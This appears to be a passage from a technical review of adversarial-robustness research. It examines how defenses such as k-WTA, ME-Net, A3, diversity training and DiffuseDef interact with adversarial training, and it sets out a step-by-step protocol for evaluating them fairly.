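| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 | +1.0, −2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 | +2.1, −0.4 |

All three gains turned into losses, probably because setting small deviations to a constant makes the gradient zero over that range. BPDA avoids this problem by substituting a function with a usable gradient.

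The 75.28% that Bunzel gives for the most robust CIFAR-10 model is the first of these AutoAttack scores. RobustBench now ranks that model second, 0.6 points behind the same network without MeanSparse. That gap is about 60 of the 10,000 test images, so it is weak evidence that MeanSparse harms this network, but the case that it helps is even weaker because a better attack could only lower the 73.10% scored with MeanSparse. The base models' scores are unlikely to change much. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, a newer attack called MALT lowered the base model's score from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image.

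All three base models in the table are adversarially trained, so these scores say nothing about what MeanSparse would do for an ordinary network.

### A3 and seven other modules

Gonçalves and colleagues train the A3 module, published in June 2026, adversarially together with its network, whereas MeanSparse is added to a finished network. They compare the result with a separately trained network that lacks the module, so the difference between the two includes any variation between training runs. They report no repeated runs to show how large that variation is.

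A3 sits near the end of the network and scales features down by an amount that depends on the image. During training, the network also produces a version with the features scaled up. The loss penalizes the network if the scaled-down version makes larger errors under attack than the scaled-up one. At test time, the network uses only the scaled-down version.

Gonçalves and colleagues compared A3 with seven earlier methods under standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART, a variant that pays special attention to images the network gets wrong. Most of the seven suppress or correct features that attacks seem to exploit. The table gives each one's added gain in percentage points for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

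| Module | Standard training, 20-step PGD | Standard training, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack | MART, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | +0.9 | −0.9 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| CIFS | +2.2 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| FPCM | +0.8 | +1.9 | +1.7 | −2.4 |
| FTA2C | +2.9 | +1.1 | +1.7 | −0.2 |
| EMFF | +1.9 | +1.6 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| FSR | +2.3 | +1.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| RiFT | +1.7 | +1.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| A3 | +9.5 | +3.0 | +2.3 | +1.4 |

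A3 has the largest gain in every column. It also does best under AutoAttack on a larger network with standard adversarial training, where it adds 3.4 points. But there are reasons for caution about modules like these. CAS and CIFS improve robustness to PGD but reduce it under AutoAttack. The gain also depends on the adversarial training method. Every module gains less with MART than with standard adversarial training, and FPCM goes from adding almost two points to losing more than two.

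At least one set of results also contains a mistake. For the larger network on CIFAR-10, RiFT's clean accuracy and all six of its scores under attack are the same to two decimal places whether the model was trained with TRADES or MART. Two separately trained networks would not produce identical results, so someone probably copied a row. The mistake affects the comparison with RiFT but not A3's own gain.

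A3's gain of 9.5 points under PGD shrinks to 3.0 under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to explain the difference, although they used it to make another point. They switched the module off in the trained network and attacked the network again, which is the control described earlier for defenses that need retraining. It splits the gain in two:

| Attack | Gain from training with A3 | Further gain from A3 at test time |
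|---|---|---|
| 20-step PGD | +2.44 | +7.10 |
| AutoAttack | +2.44 | +0.56 |

Training with the A3 module improved the network by the same amount under PGD and AutoAttack. Using the module at test time adds 7 points against PGD but only about half a point against AutoAttack. This is consistent with the module mostly making adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without removing many of them. Switching the module off at test time also raises clean accuracy from 84.37% to 85.11%, so an owner might reasonably train with it and then leave it off.

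Gonçalves and colleagues looked for three of the usual signs of gradient masking and found none, which is only weak evidence against it. None of the attacks was designed for A3. An obvious attack to try would make adversarial images with the module switched off and test them with it switched on, as Zhang and colleagues did with CrossMax. If all of those images still fooled the model, the remaining half point would disappear, but the 2.4 points from training would be unaffected.

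The paper includes no ordinarily trained network with A3, and adding one would be hard because the module's training loss uses attacked images.

### How much a small gain is worth

A gain of one or two points on a strong base model is worth having if it is real. The top plain network on RobustBench beats the best one from 2023 by 2.6 points, but it used a deeper network and 300 million synthetic training images instead of 50 million. An add-on that gave half that gain with almost no computation would be efficient by comparison.

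Such gains are smaller than the errors that attacks make on unfamiliar components. MeanSparse's scores fell by 2.2 to 3.1 points under a better attack, more than the gain in each case. Testing on more images would not have revealed this, because it only reduces the effect of chance, and AutoAttack kept missing adversarial examples on the defended model.

How far to trust a small gain therefore depends on what the defense adds. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, propose an add-on that leaves little for an attack to trip over. They run the training images through a finished network, record the features that reach its last layer, and find the directions in which those features vary most. They score each direction $u_i$ for each class $c$ by

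$$s_c(u_i)=\lambda_i\,(\beta_c^{\top}u_i)^2$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along that direction and $\beta_c$ holds the last layer's weights for the class. A direction scores highly if the features vary a lot along it and the class depends on it. The method keeps the highest-scoring directions for each class and removes the rest from the last layer's weights.

The resulting network has the same shape and speed as the base model, with slightly different weights. It has no extra steps and no new flat regions, so AutoAttack should work about as well on it as on the base model, and $e_{DA}$ should be close to $e_A$. Singh and colleagues report consistent gains under both adaptive and transfer attacks. Their theoretical argument covers only a simplified model and perturbations limited in overall size, rather than the usual limit of 8 levels per value.

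The benefit of an added defense also depends on the strength of the base model. AID-purifier lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, it raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%. A stronger attack reduced that to 25.0%, still a gain of 14.5 points. But the base model was weak. Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training can give more than 40% on the same task, so training the base model better could have raised robust accuracy about twice as much as adding AID-purifier did.

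Some add-ons aim to improve clean accuracy instead, and for those a small loss of robustness may be acceptable. MixedNUTS combines a robust network with an ordinary one that has higher clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists it at 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy. The robust network is probably the one at the top of the leaderboard, which has 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy. If so, MixedNUTS raises its clean accuracy by almost eight points and lowers its robust accuracy by less than one, which most users would accept.

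None of these added gains shows how a defense would affect an ordinary network. But if the defense doesn't change the weights, researchers can find out with little or no training. They can download an ordinary network as easily as a robust one, attach the same defense and run the same attacks, which completes the table of four models.

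## Defenses trained together with adversarial training

If a defense is in place during adversarial training, the attack that generates the training images has to target the network and the defense together. Anything that weakens this attack also weakens the training. Defenses added after adversarial training avoid this problem because the network has already learned to resist attacks. The worst of these lowered robust accuracy by a few points, while some defenses trained together with the network lowered it by far more.

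### How a defense can spoil adversarial training

Adversarial training is supposed to lower the loss on the worst permitted version of each image. In practice it lowers the loss on whatever version its attack happens to find. If $\delta^*$ is the worst permitted perturbation and $\delta_{\text{atk}}$ is the one that the attack finds, then

$$L(\theta,x+\delta^*)=\underbrace{L(\theta,x+\delta_{\text{atk}})}_{\text{what training lowers}}+\underbrace{L(\theta,x+\delta^*)-L(\theta,x+\delta_{\text{atk}})}_{\text{what the attack misses}}$$

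When the attack is good, the second term is small, and lowering the first term makes the network more robust. When a defense masks gradients, the second term can be large from the start, so the network can reach a low training loss and still be easy to fool. Training can also make the second term larger, because a change that makes the attack fail lowers the training loss just as real robustness does. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on a one-step attack failed in a similar way.

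In the extreme case, the gradients carry no useful information, so the attack changes pixel values in more or less arbitrary directions. Adversarial training then becomes little more than training on noisy images, which gives much weaker protection.

Tramèr and colleagues report that many defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, which they attribute to a weak training attack. They list only three of the thirteen defenses in this group: k-WTA, ME-Net and asymmetrical adversarial training. They also note that in 2018 Athalye and colleagues had already seen a defense make adversarial training less effective.

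### k-WTA loses almost everything

k-WTA masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest values in each layer, so the network's output jumps whenever a small change to the image alters which values are the largest. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image, changes of less than 0.1% were enough to make it jump to a new level, and between jumps it stayed roughly constant. The gradient describes only the tiny plateau that the image is on.

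"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" reported that, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 with k-WTA had 13.1% robust accuracy with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training, measured with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues first tried 400 steps of PGD, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to succeed only by chance. To smooth out the fluctuations, they then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step. After 100 steps, this attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

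They did not train a matching network without k-WTA, but they mention elsewhere that the same architecture reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. The added gain of k-WTA is therefore about −40 points; going by the published score, it would have been up to 10. Because the stand-alone gain is zero, the interaction is also about −40 points. Testing k-WTA only on an ordinary network, even with the best attack, would have shown no benefit but given no reason to suspect harm.

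A weak training attack may be only part of the explanation. Tramèr and colleagues also suggest that the jagged loss could create new adversarial examples where an ordinary network would be confidently right. If so, a better training attack would recover only part of the lost robustness. Testing this would require training k-WTA against the averaged attack, which needs two million gradient computations per image, compared with seven in the PGD training described earlier. Averaging over fewer copies might be enough, but even 100 copies would require 100 times as much computation per attack step.

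### ME-Net helps alone and hurts in combination

ME-Net randomly deletes many of an image's pixels and fills them in with a method for estimating the missing entries of a matrix. The classifier trains on the reconstructed images. When combined with adversarial training, ME-Net trains on examples from PGD attacks against the whole system, which use BPDA to approximate the gradient of the reconstruction step.

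That attack ignores the randomness. Each gradient depends on which pixels ME-Net happened to delete, and the next deletion will be different. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at every step and got much lower scores than with the original attack:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Original attack | Averaged over 40 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| ME-Net, ordinary training | 35% | 15% |
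| ME-Net, adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

Adversarial training alone gives this architecture over 40%, so the gain from adding ME-Net changed from as much as +10 points to −8 or worse. On its own, ME-Net still gains about 15 points, because an ordinary network scores about zero at this budget. ME-Net is therefore a real example of the crossover that the hypothetical defense X illustrated. The evidence for harm is weaker than for k-WTA, because a different training recipe could explain part of an eight-point difference.

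The likely cause is again the training attack, which was the same kind that had made ME-Net's robustness look 18 to 20 points too high. Averaging over 40 deletions during training might fix this, but each attack step would take 40 times as much computation. A second version of ME-Net with a slower reconstruction method scored 13% without adversarial training. Training it adversarially would have taken about ten years of processor time, so Tramèr and colleagues didn't test the combination.

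They also switched off ME-Net and attacked the ordinarily trained classifier alone, but could not get its accuracy below 10%. Roughly 10 of the 15 points therefore come from training on damaged images, and about 5 from damaging the image at test time. Some of ME-Net's benefit is real, but it probably overlaps with what adversarial training already provides.

### A training attack with the wrong target

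An attack used in training can also fail when the gradients are good. Asymmetrical adversarial training uses one detector for each class. The "frog" detector, for example, learns to give a high score to unmodified images of frogs and a low score to all other images, including attacked ones. One version of the defense picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, but rejects the image if that score is low.

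The inventors trained each detector on attacked images of the other classes but only on clean images of its own class. The frog detector therefore learned to reject a truck altered to look like a frog, but not to recognize a frog altered to look like a truck.

Tramèr and colleagues saw no signs of gradient masking and at first expected this defense to withstand attack. They then ran 100 steps of PGD toward each wrong class in turn, with the detectors' thresholds set to reject 5% of clean images. Robust accuracy fell from the published 55% to 37%, which they describe as lower than full PGD adversarial training achieves. More steps and restarts lowered it by only about one more point, so 37% is probably close to the true value. They suggest that training every detector on attacked images of every class might make the defense stronger. Adversarial training is part of this defense's design, so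 there is no version without it to compare.

Mixup inference, another of the thirteen, did no measurable damage. It blends the input with 15 other images, one at a time, and averages the network's class scores over the blends. Its strongest version used an adversarially trained network that scored 42.5% without blending. The inventors reported about 57% with blending, under their own adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues ran 50 steps of PGD through the full blending process and got 43.9%, which reduced the gain from about 14 points to 1.4. Blending is a weighted average, so gradients pass through it easily, and there is no obvious way it would weaken an attack used in training.

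### Diversity training depends on the budget

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) reports the best-documented positive interaction with adversarial training. Diversity training penalizes an ensemble when its networks' gradients point in similar directions, so a change that raises one network's loss should be less likely to raise the others'.

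They combined diversity training with ensemble adversarial training, in which the training images include one-step attacks made on a separate, already trained network. Because that network is fixed, diversity training cannot do its main harm, which is to weaken the attacks used in training.

The paper gives scores for all four models. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of five networks under the momentum iterative method, with budgets of 0.03 (about 8/255) and 0.09 (about 23/255):

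| Ensemble | Budget | Neither | Diversity only | Adversarial only | Both | Stand-alone gain | Added gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-4 | 0.03 | 9.0 | 35.0 | 59.9 | 66.9 | +26.0 | +7.0 | −19.0 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.03 | 10.2 | 50.0 | 66.5 | 74.1 | +39.8 | +7.6 | −32.2 |
| Mixed | 0.03 | 10.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 69.2 | +31.8 | +2.3 | −29.5 |
| Conv-4 | 0.09 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 38.6 | 55.4 | +0.1 | +16.8 | +16.7 |
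| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 6.3 | 11.7 | 30.5 | 47.4 | +5.4 | +16.9 | +11.5 |
| Mixed | 0.09 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 27.9 | 39.7 | +1.2 | +11.8 | +10.6 |

At the small budget, diversity training helps a lot by itself but only a little when added to adversarial training. At the large budget, it has almost no effect by itself but adds 12 to 17 points to the adversarially trained ensembles. These differences go in the same direction if gains are measured as the share of remaining errors removed, or if the strongest of the paper's five attacks on each model is used.

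A plausible explanation is that each defense works only within a limited range of attack strengths. At 0.03, either defense alone protects many of the same images, so adding the second helps less. At 0.09, the attack defeats an ordinary ensemble with or without diversity training, but adversarial training weakens the attack's effect enough for diversity to help again. Someone testing diversity training alone at 0.09 would have rejected it even though it was useful in combination, which is the kind of mistake that critics of stand-alone testing worry about.

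The attack was fairly weak, however. The attacker made images in ten steps on a substitute ensemble with the same architecture and training data, and never used the defended model's gradients or outputs. This is a fair test of diversity training, which aims only to stop such transferred attacks, but a white-box attack could give different results. ADP, a similar method for making an ensemble's networks disagree, scored 48.4% in its inventors' white-box tests at a budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that to 0% by taking more and larger steps, repeating the attack, and adding a second kind of attack.

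Some of the stand-alone gains may also come from training on noisy images. Kariyappa and Qureshi added noisy copies of the images to the training data for diversity training, but apparently not for the plain ensembles. Training a plain ensemble on the same noisy images would show how much the noise contributes.

### DiffuseDef, a defense for text

*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defends language models that classify text. Attackers replace words with near-synonyms or introduce small misspellings until the model misclassifies the text. DiffuseDef makes ten noisy copies of the model's internal representation of a text, removes the noise with a small trained denoiser, and averages the results. The rest of the model stays frozen while the denoiser is trained, so DiffuseDef leaves the earlier adversarial training intact.

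The paper's results supply all four models for AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories. The model is BERT, and the adversarial training method, FreeLB++, perturbs the numerical representations of words:

| Attack | Neither | DiffuseDef only | Adversarial only | Both | Stand-alone gain | Added gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.2 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 84.5 | +70.1 | +29.8 | −40.3 |
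| TextBugger | 25.4 | 80.9 | 56.5 | 86.0 | +55.5 | +29.5 | −26.0 |
| BERT-Attack | 27.1 | 80.5 | 44.6 | 84.6 | +53.4 | +40.0 | −13.4 |

DiffuseDef and adversarial training don't seem to interfere with each other, even though their interaction is strongly negative. Under TextFooler, their combined gain is 40 points less than the sum of their separate gains. Clean accuracy is about 95%, so no defense could add more than about 40 points to the adversarially trained model's 54.7%. Since DiffuseDef gains 70 points alone, about 30 points of the shortfall are unavoidable.

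Li and colleagues instead remove one part of DiffuseDef at a time. Under TextFooler, removing adversarial training lowers accuracy by only 4.2 points, while removing the denoising lowers it to 57.1% and removing the averaging lowers it to 64.2%. Adversarial training adds 44.5 points to an undefended model, but it looks unimportant here because it mostly protects texts that DiffuseDef would have protected without it.

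In the same results, DiffuseDef's averaging and denoising add much more together than the sum of their separate gains. Starting from the adversarially trained model, averaging alone adds 2.4 points and denoising alone adds 9.5, but the two together add 29.8.

All of these figures come from black-box attacks that query the model to find out which words matter most. DiffuseDef's random noise disrupts this search, and TextFooler needed about twice as many queries against it. DiffuseDef also raised the adversarially trained version's accuracy from 19.6% to 59.4% under one white-box attack and from 58.2% to 68.1% under another. On a different base model, which already used random noise and masking, it added only 2.1 points under the first attack. Neither white-box attack was designed for DiffuseDef. ME-Net lost 18 to 20 points under an attack that accounted for its randomness, so someone should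 test DiffuseDef the same way before relying on its larger gains.

### PatchGuard and the images that training needs

Adversarial training may also need another component to work well. In anomaly detection, a system learns from normal images, such as photographs of undamaged factory parts, and has to flag abnormal ones. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian et al., 2025) argues that ordinary adversarial training works poorly here because the training set contains no anomalies, so the system cannot learn to recognize attacked ones.

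PatchGuard creates artificial anomalies by distorting part of the main object in normal images. It then trains a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, on attacked versions of both the normal and the distorted images. Its results are AUROC scores rather than accuracies. AUROC is the chance that the system gives a random anomaly a higher anomaly score than a random normal image. Random guessing scores 50%, and a successful attack can push the AUROC toward zero.

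On MVTec AD, a collection of industrial photographs, six earlier detectors scored between 0% and 14% under a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255. After Nafez and colleagues trained them adversarially, they scored between 5% and 27%. PatchGuard, which is also trained adversarially, scored 71.1%. If PatchGuard without adversarial training scored as low as the other six did, adversarial training would add about 60 or 70 points to its score and no more than 20 to any of theirs.

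That would be a large positive interaction, but the artificial anomalies explain only part of it. GLASS, one of the six, also creates artificial anomalies and reached only 26.7% with adversarial training. PatchGuard still scored 62.0% when Nafez and colleagues gave it GLASS's anomalies. Much of PatchGuard's advantage must therefore come from other parts of its design.

PatchGuard directly tests one of those parts, a penalty in the training loss that makes the network spread its attention over more patches. It compares versions with and without the penalty, both adversarially trained. On four datasets, the penalty raised detection scores under attack by 8 to 11 points and lowered clean scores by 1 to 3. The training attack had only ten steps, but the finished system held up against one with 1,000. Several other strong attacks, including AutoAttack, lowered its score on MVTec AD by at most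 about two more points. This is what one would expect if the training attack was good enough, and the opposite of what happened with k-WTA.

### Weak defenses combined with each other

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations of weak defenses, rather than a defense added to adversarial training, with white-box attacks designed for those combinations. A stronger defense should force the attacker to change an image more. The paper measured this change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's pixel values, which were on a scale from 0 to 1.

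Feature squeezing compares the network's predictions for the original image, a copy with fewer colors and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. The second system, specialists+1, combines a general classifier with classifiers that each handle only some of the classes. The third runs three unrelated detectors and rejects an image if any of them flags it.

| Combination | Dataset | Change needed, no defense | Change needed, combination |
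|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives 1.74 on this scale, so the changes needed on CIFAR-10 are small even with the defenses.

Combining the parts of feature squeezing adds little protection. On MNIST, color reduction alone already required a change of 3.86. On CIFAR-10, color reduction alone seemed to require a larger change (0.95) than the full system did (0.60). An image that gets past the full system usually has to fool the color-reduced copy too, so the attack on color reduction alone probably did not find the smallest possible changes.

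He and colleagues also found that the three detectors combine so poorly partly because they make some of the same mistakes. Images made to fool one detector also fooled another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair. Adding a second detector helps little if it usually misses the same images as the first.

Later results are similar. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks that store numbers at different precisions, and Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 1.5% on CIFAR-10. However, none of the combinations in the 2017 study included an adversarially trained classifier. k-WTA and ME-Net are better evidence of how a weak defense affects a strong one when the two are combined, and they suggest that the weak defense can make the strong one less effective.

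### Predicting conflicts with Def\Con

Training every combination is expensive, so a way to predict conflicts in advance would be valuable. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose one called Def\Con. It covers defenses against different threats, such as theft of the model, leaks of private training data and adversarial examples. For a defense A applied before a defense B, it asks a short series of questions:

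1. Do A and B act at the same stage (before, during or after training)? If so, they conflict when B changes the whole model or the whole dataset, because B may then undo A's work.
2. If they act at different stages, does A rely on a weakness that B removes? If so, they conflict. Otherwise they are compatible.

For example, some owners watermark a model by training it to give a particular wrong answer whenever an image contains a white square. Adversarial training tends to remove such hidden responses, so Def\Con correctly predicts that adversarial training will damage the watermark.

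Def\Con correctly classified seven of eight combinations that earlier papers had tested. Duddu and colleagues tested 30 more on two image datasets, where its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on compatible pairs and on conflicting pairs) was 86%. A simpler rule, that defenses are compatible whenever they act at different stages, scored 36%.

These results provide little evidence about combining two defenses against adversarial examples, because adversarial training was the only such defense in the experiments. Duddu and colleagues also left out the ten pairs in which both defenses act during training, for which Def\Con always predicts a conflict.

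That prediction would be right for k-WTA but apparently wrong for diversity training, which raised accuracy under transferred attacks, and for the A3 module, which added three points under AutoAttack. The rule assumes that a second round of training overwrites the first, but these defenses train the network for both purposes at once. Def\Con also doesn't consider whether the attack used in adversarial training still works alongside the other defense, which seems to have mattered most for k-WTA and ME-Net.

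### Do stand-alone results predict combined ones?

A defense's gain on its own does not reliably predict how much it adds to adversarial training, or even whether it helps. ME-Net gained about 15 points alone but probably lost at least 8 in combination. Diversity training gained almost nothing alone at the larger budget but 12 to 17 points in combination. DiffuseDef helped in both settings, but by very different amounts.

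Testing a defense without adversarial training can still give a useful warning if the test includes both a weak attack and a strong one. On ordinarily trained networks, stronger attacks lowered k-WTA's score by 13 points and ME-Net's by 20. An attack that misses so many adversarial examples on an ordinary network is a bad choice for adversarial training. Researchers can find this out before they start adversarial training, and then either strengthen the training attack or decide not to combine the two methods.

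A combination can fall short even without such a gap, as asymmetrical adversarial training did with no sign of gradient masking. A defense that fails completely on its own might still add something to adversarial training. The Odds are Odd detected none of the attacked images when Tramèr and colleagues made each one produce nearly the same class scores as a harmless image of another class. They note that such imitation is hard against an adversarially trained network, so the detector might do better there, but they leave the question open. Settling it would require testing the detector on an adversarially trained network, using an attack designed for the pair.

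## Running the comparison step by step

The seven steps below show how to measure a defense's gain with and without adversarial training, using an image classifier, such as a CIFAR-10 network, as the example.

### 1. State the question and the threat model

Before training anything, researchers should write down whether the study is meant to measure the stand-alone gain, the added gain, or the interaction, or to choose which complete system to deploy. If they decide later, they will be tempted to report whichever comparison came out best. They should also write down the smallest gain that would matter, because it determines how many test images the study needs.

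All the models need the same threat model. Carlini and colleagues require it to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. A defense may keep something secret only if its owner can easily replace the secret and an attacker can't work it out from queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for every image meet both conditions, but a single random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

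Two perturbation budgets are better than one, because diversity training alone looked useless at one budget and very good at another. If someone later rejects a bad result because they say the attack doesn't count, the threat model was probably too vague.

### 2. Fix the network, the data and the way of choosing a model

Every model should have the same architecture, training images and number of epochs, except where the defense itself changes one of these. Pan and Yao (2026) provide a good template in *FastAT Benchmark*, which compares more than twenty adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 with each method for 100 epochs, using no extra data. They set aside 1,000 training images beforehand and, for each method, kept the version of the network that scored best on those images under ten-step PGD.

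Robust accuracy goes up and down during adversarial training, so the result depends on which checkpoint the researcher uses. Choosing the checkpoint by its test-set accuracy would make the final score too high, so the researcher needs a separate set of images to choose it.

The attack used to choose between versions of a defense also has to work on that defense, or the procedure will favor the version that masks gradients best. Something like this seems to have happened to ELLE, one of the methods in the benchmark. Its three runs averaged 50.7% under ten-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3. Those figures are consistent with two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%, so the selection rule probably kept a network with almost no robustness because it looked robust under PGD.

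Training settings affect robustness even when no model has had adversarial training. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, found that a lower learning rate improved robustness to transferred attacks by up to 64%, while a higher one improved robustness to query-based attacks by up to 28%. When a defense comes with its own learning rate, its apparent resistance to one kind of black-box attack could therefore come from that rate rather than from its design.

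### 3. Build the four models and their controls

The comparison requires training one network normally and one adversarially, each with and without the defense. If the defense requires retraining the network, each pair also needs the control described earlier. This control is the retrained network with the defense turned off or, for a defense like k-WTA that is part of the network, a separately trained network without it.

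The two undefended models are a check on the attack and the training. At 8/255, a white-box attack should reduce the ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero, and if it doesn't, the attack has a fault. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained without extra data should score between 44% and 51% under AutoAttack. A score of 35% would point to a fault in the training, and almost any defense added to that model would seem to help.

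### 4. Use one recipe for adversarial training

Small choices in adversarial training can change robust accuracy by more than most new defenses do. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the original PGD training on CIFAR-10 and found that the network was most robust shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. Further training improved its accuracy on attacked training images but reduced it on attacked test images. Stopping early matched nearly all the gains reported for newer training methods, including TRADES.

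Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, varied the other settings one at a time. Weight decay had the largest effect. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, measured what 500,000 extra images without human labels would add, using an ordinary classifier to label them. The table shows these effects, along with that of averaging a network's weights over the course of training:

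| Change to the recipe | Robust accuracy before | After | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the best point, not at the end | 48.6% | 56.8% | +8.2 | Rice and colleagues |
| Add 500,000 extra images | 50.8% | 58.4% | +7.6 | Gowal and colleagues |
| Average the weights | 44.3% | 50.5% | +6.2 | Pan and Yao |
| Raise weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | 46.4% | 52.2% | +5.8 | Pang and colleagues |

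The networks and attacks differ between rows, and the first row is slightly too favorable because Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose the best checkpoint. Still, each of these changes added more than the three points that the A3 module added under AutoAttack. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reports a gain of 9 points without outside data, using images from generative models trained only on the original training set.

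These differences are hard to detect from clean accuracy, which moved by only 0.2 points when weight decay changed. Pang and colleagues listed the settings of 21 papers on adversarial training and found three different values of weight decay and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs. If researchers take their baseline from one of these papers and train their own defense with another's settings, the "added gain" may come entirely from the difference in weight decay.

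Even a careful benchmark can contain this mistake. Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. NuAT, one of the best single-step methods, scores 50.1% on CIFAR-10, almost 6 points above PGD training without weight averaging but 0.4 points below PGD training with it. The second comparison is the fair one because the benchmark uses weight averaging for the single-step methods.

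For CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues recommend a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 0.0005, which are reasonable defaults to combine with early stopping on separate images. PGD training or TRADES is a safer baseline than MART, because MART can mask gradients. A large network that Gowal and colleagues trained with MART scored 71.1% under 20-step PGD but 60.6% under stronger attacks.

One fixed recipe can also be unfair to a defense that needs different settings. Pang and colleagues found that networks with certain activation functions did much worse at the usual weight decay, so they used a tenth of that value for those networks. The remedy is to try the same number of settings for every model, choose between them on the images set aside, and report the results at the default settings as well.

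### 5. Fit an attack to each model

Each model should face an equally strong attack, which usually means using different attacks. The evaluator first runs AutoAttack on every model, then adapts an attack to each defended model, passing gradients through the whole defense and averaging them over any randomness. The evaluator also saves every attacked image and tests the images made for each model on all the others. Any image within the budget is a legitimate attack on any model, and this test catches many cases of gradient masking with little extra computation.

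An image counts as robust only if every attack on it fails. Carlini and colleagues recommend this over averaging the success rates of separate attacks or comparing two defenses that were each tested with a different attack. With a randomized defense, an attacker who tries the same image often enough may succeed by luck, so the final test should use fresh random numbers and the same number of tries for every model.

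You can check whether an attack has run long enough by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether it succeeds more often. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at this budget generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. The attack's random starting points matter much less. When Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds for RobustBench, the scores hardly changed.

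The attack used in adversarial training also needs checking before training begins. Against the ordinarily trained network with the defense, it should do nearly as well as the best attack available. If it falls well short, as it did for ME-Net, averaging over more random draws or using more attack steps may close the gap. Gowal and colleagues warn that training with fewer than seven steps often produces networks that mask gradients.

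The comparison should be repeated after training, because a network can learn to defeat the attack it trains on. Carlini and colleagues call it dangerous to use the same attack for training and testing, even if it was the strongest known when training began.

### 6. Remove components one at a time

Most defenses have several parts, and some are only there to repair damage done by others. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing everything meant to provide security and attacking what remains. If the stripped model still looks robust, the remaining parts are probably breaking the attack, so the attack can't be trusted on the full defense either. They also suggest setting any adjustable constant to a value at which the defense should fail, and checking that it does.

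The next step is to remove the security components one at a time. Gupta and Passerone retrain the network after each removal, which shows whether the component is worth including. Switching a component off without retraining shows only what it does at test time. The two results can differ a lot, as they did for A3, so a component that acts at both training and test time needs both tests.

Removing one component at a time from a three-component defense gives three versions, or six models if each version is built with and without adversarial training. Testing every combination of components would take sixteen models, which usually isn't necessary. Tramèr and colleagues found that defeating one or two components was often enough to defeat a complicated defense, so those components deserve the closest study.

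Two results of removing a defense's components are easy to misread. If removing any one component changes the score little but removing all of them changes it a lot, the components protect the same images, and a simpler defense would probably do as well. If the score drops sharply after removing a component that was never meant to add security, that component may have been obstructing the attack.

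Carlini and colleagues want researchers to justify combining techniques, and the justification should include a prediction that could turn out false. For example, if adversarial training helps The Odds are Odd by making a harmless image's class scores harder to imitate, an attacker should need a visibly larger perturbation to imitate them on an adversarially trained network. A researcher can measure the size of that perturbation before testing the full combination.

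### 7. Report every score with its uncertainty

If a model correctly classifies a share $p$ of $n$ attacked images, the standard error of its robust accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical error from testing these images and not others. At 50% robust accuracy on 1,000 images, it is about 1.6 percentage points for one model, 2.2 for the difference between two separately tested models, and 3.2 for the interaction, which combines four models. If both ordinary networks score close to zero, they add almost no error, and the interaction's standard error is closer to 2.2 points. Using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images reduces the first three figures to 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 points.

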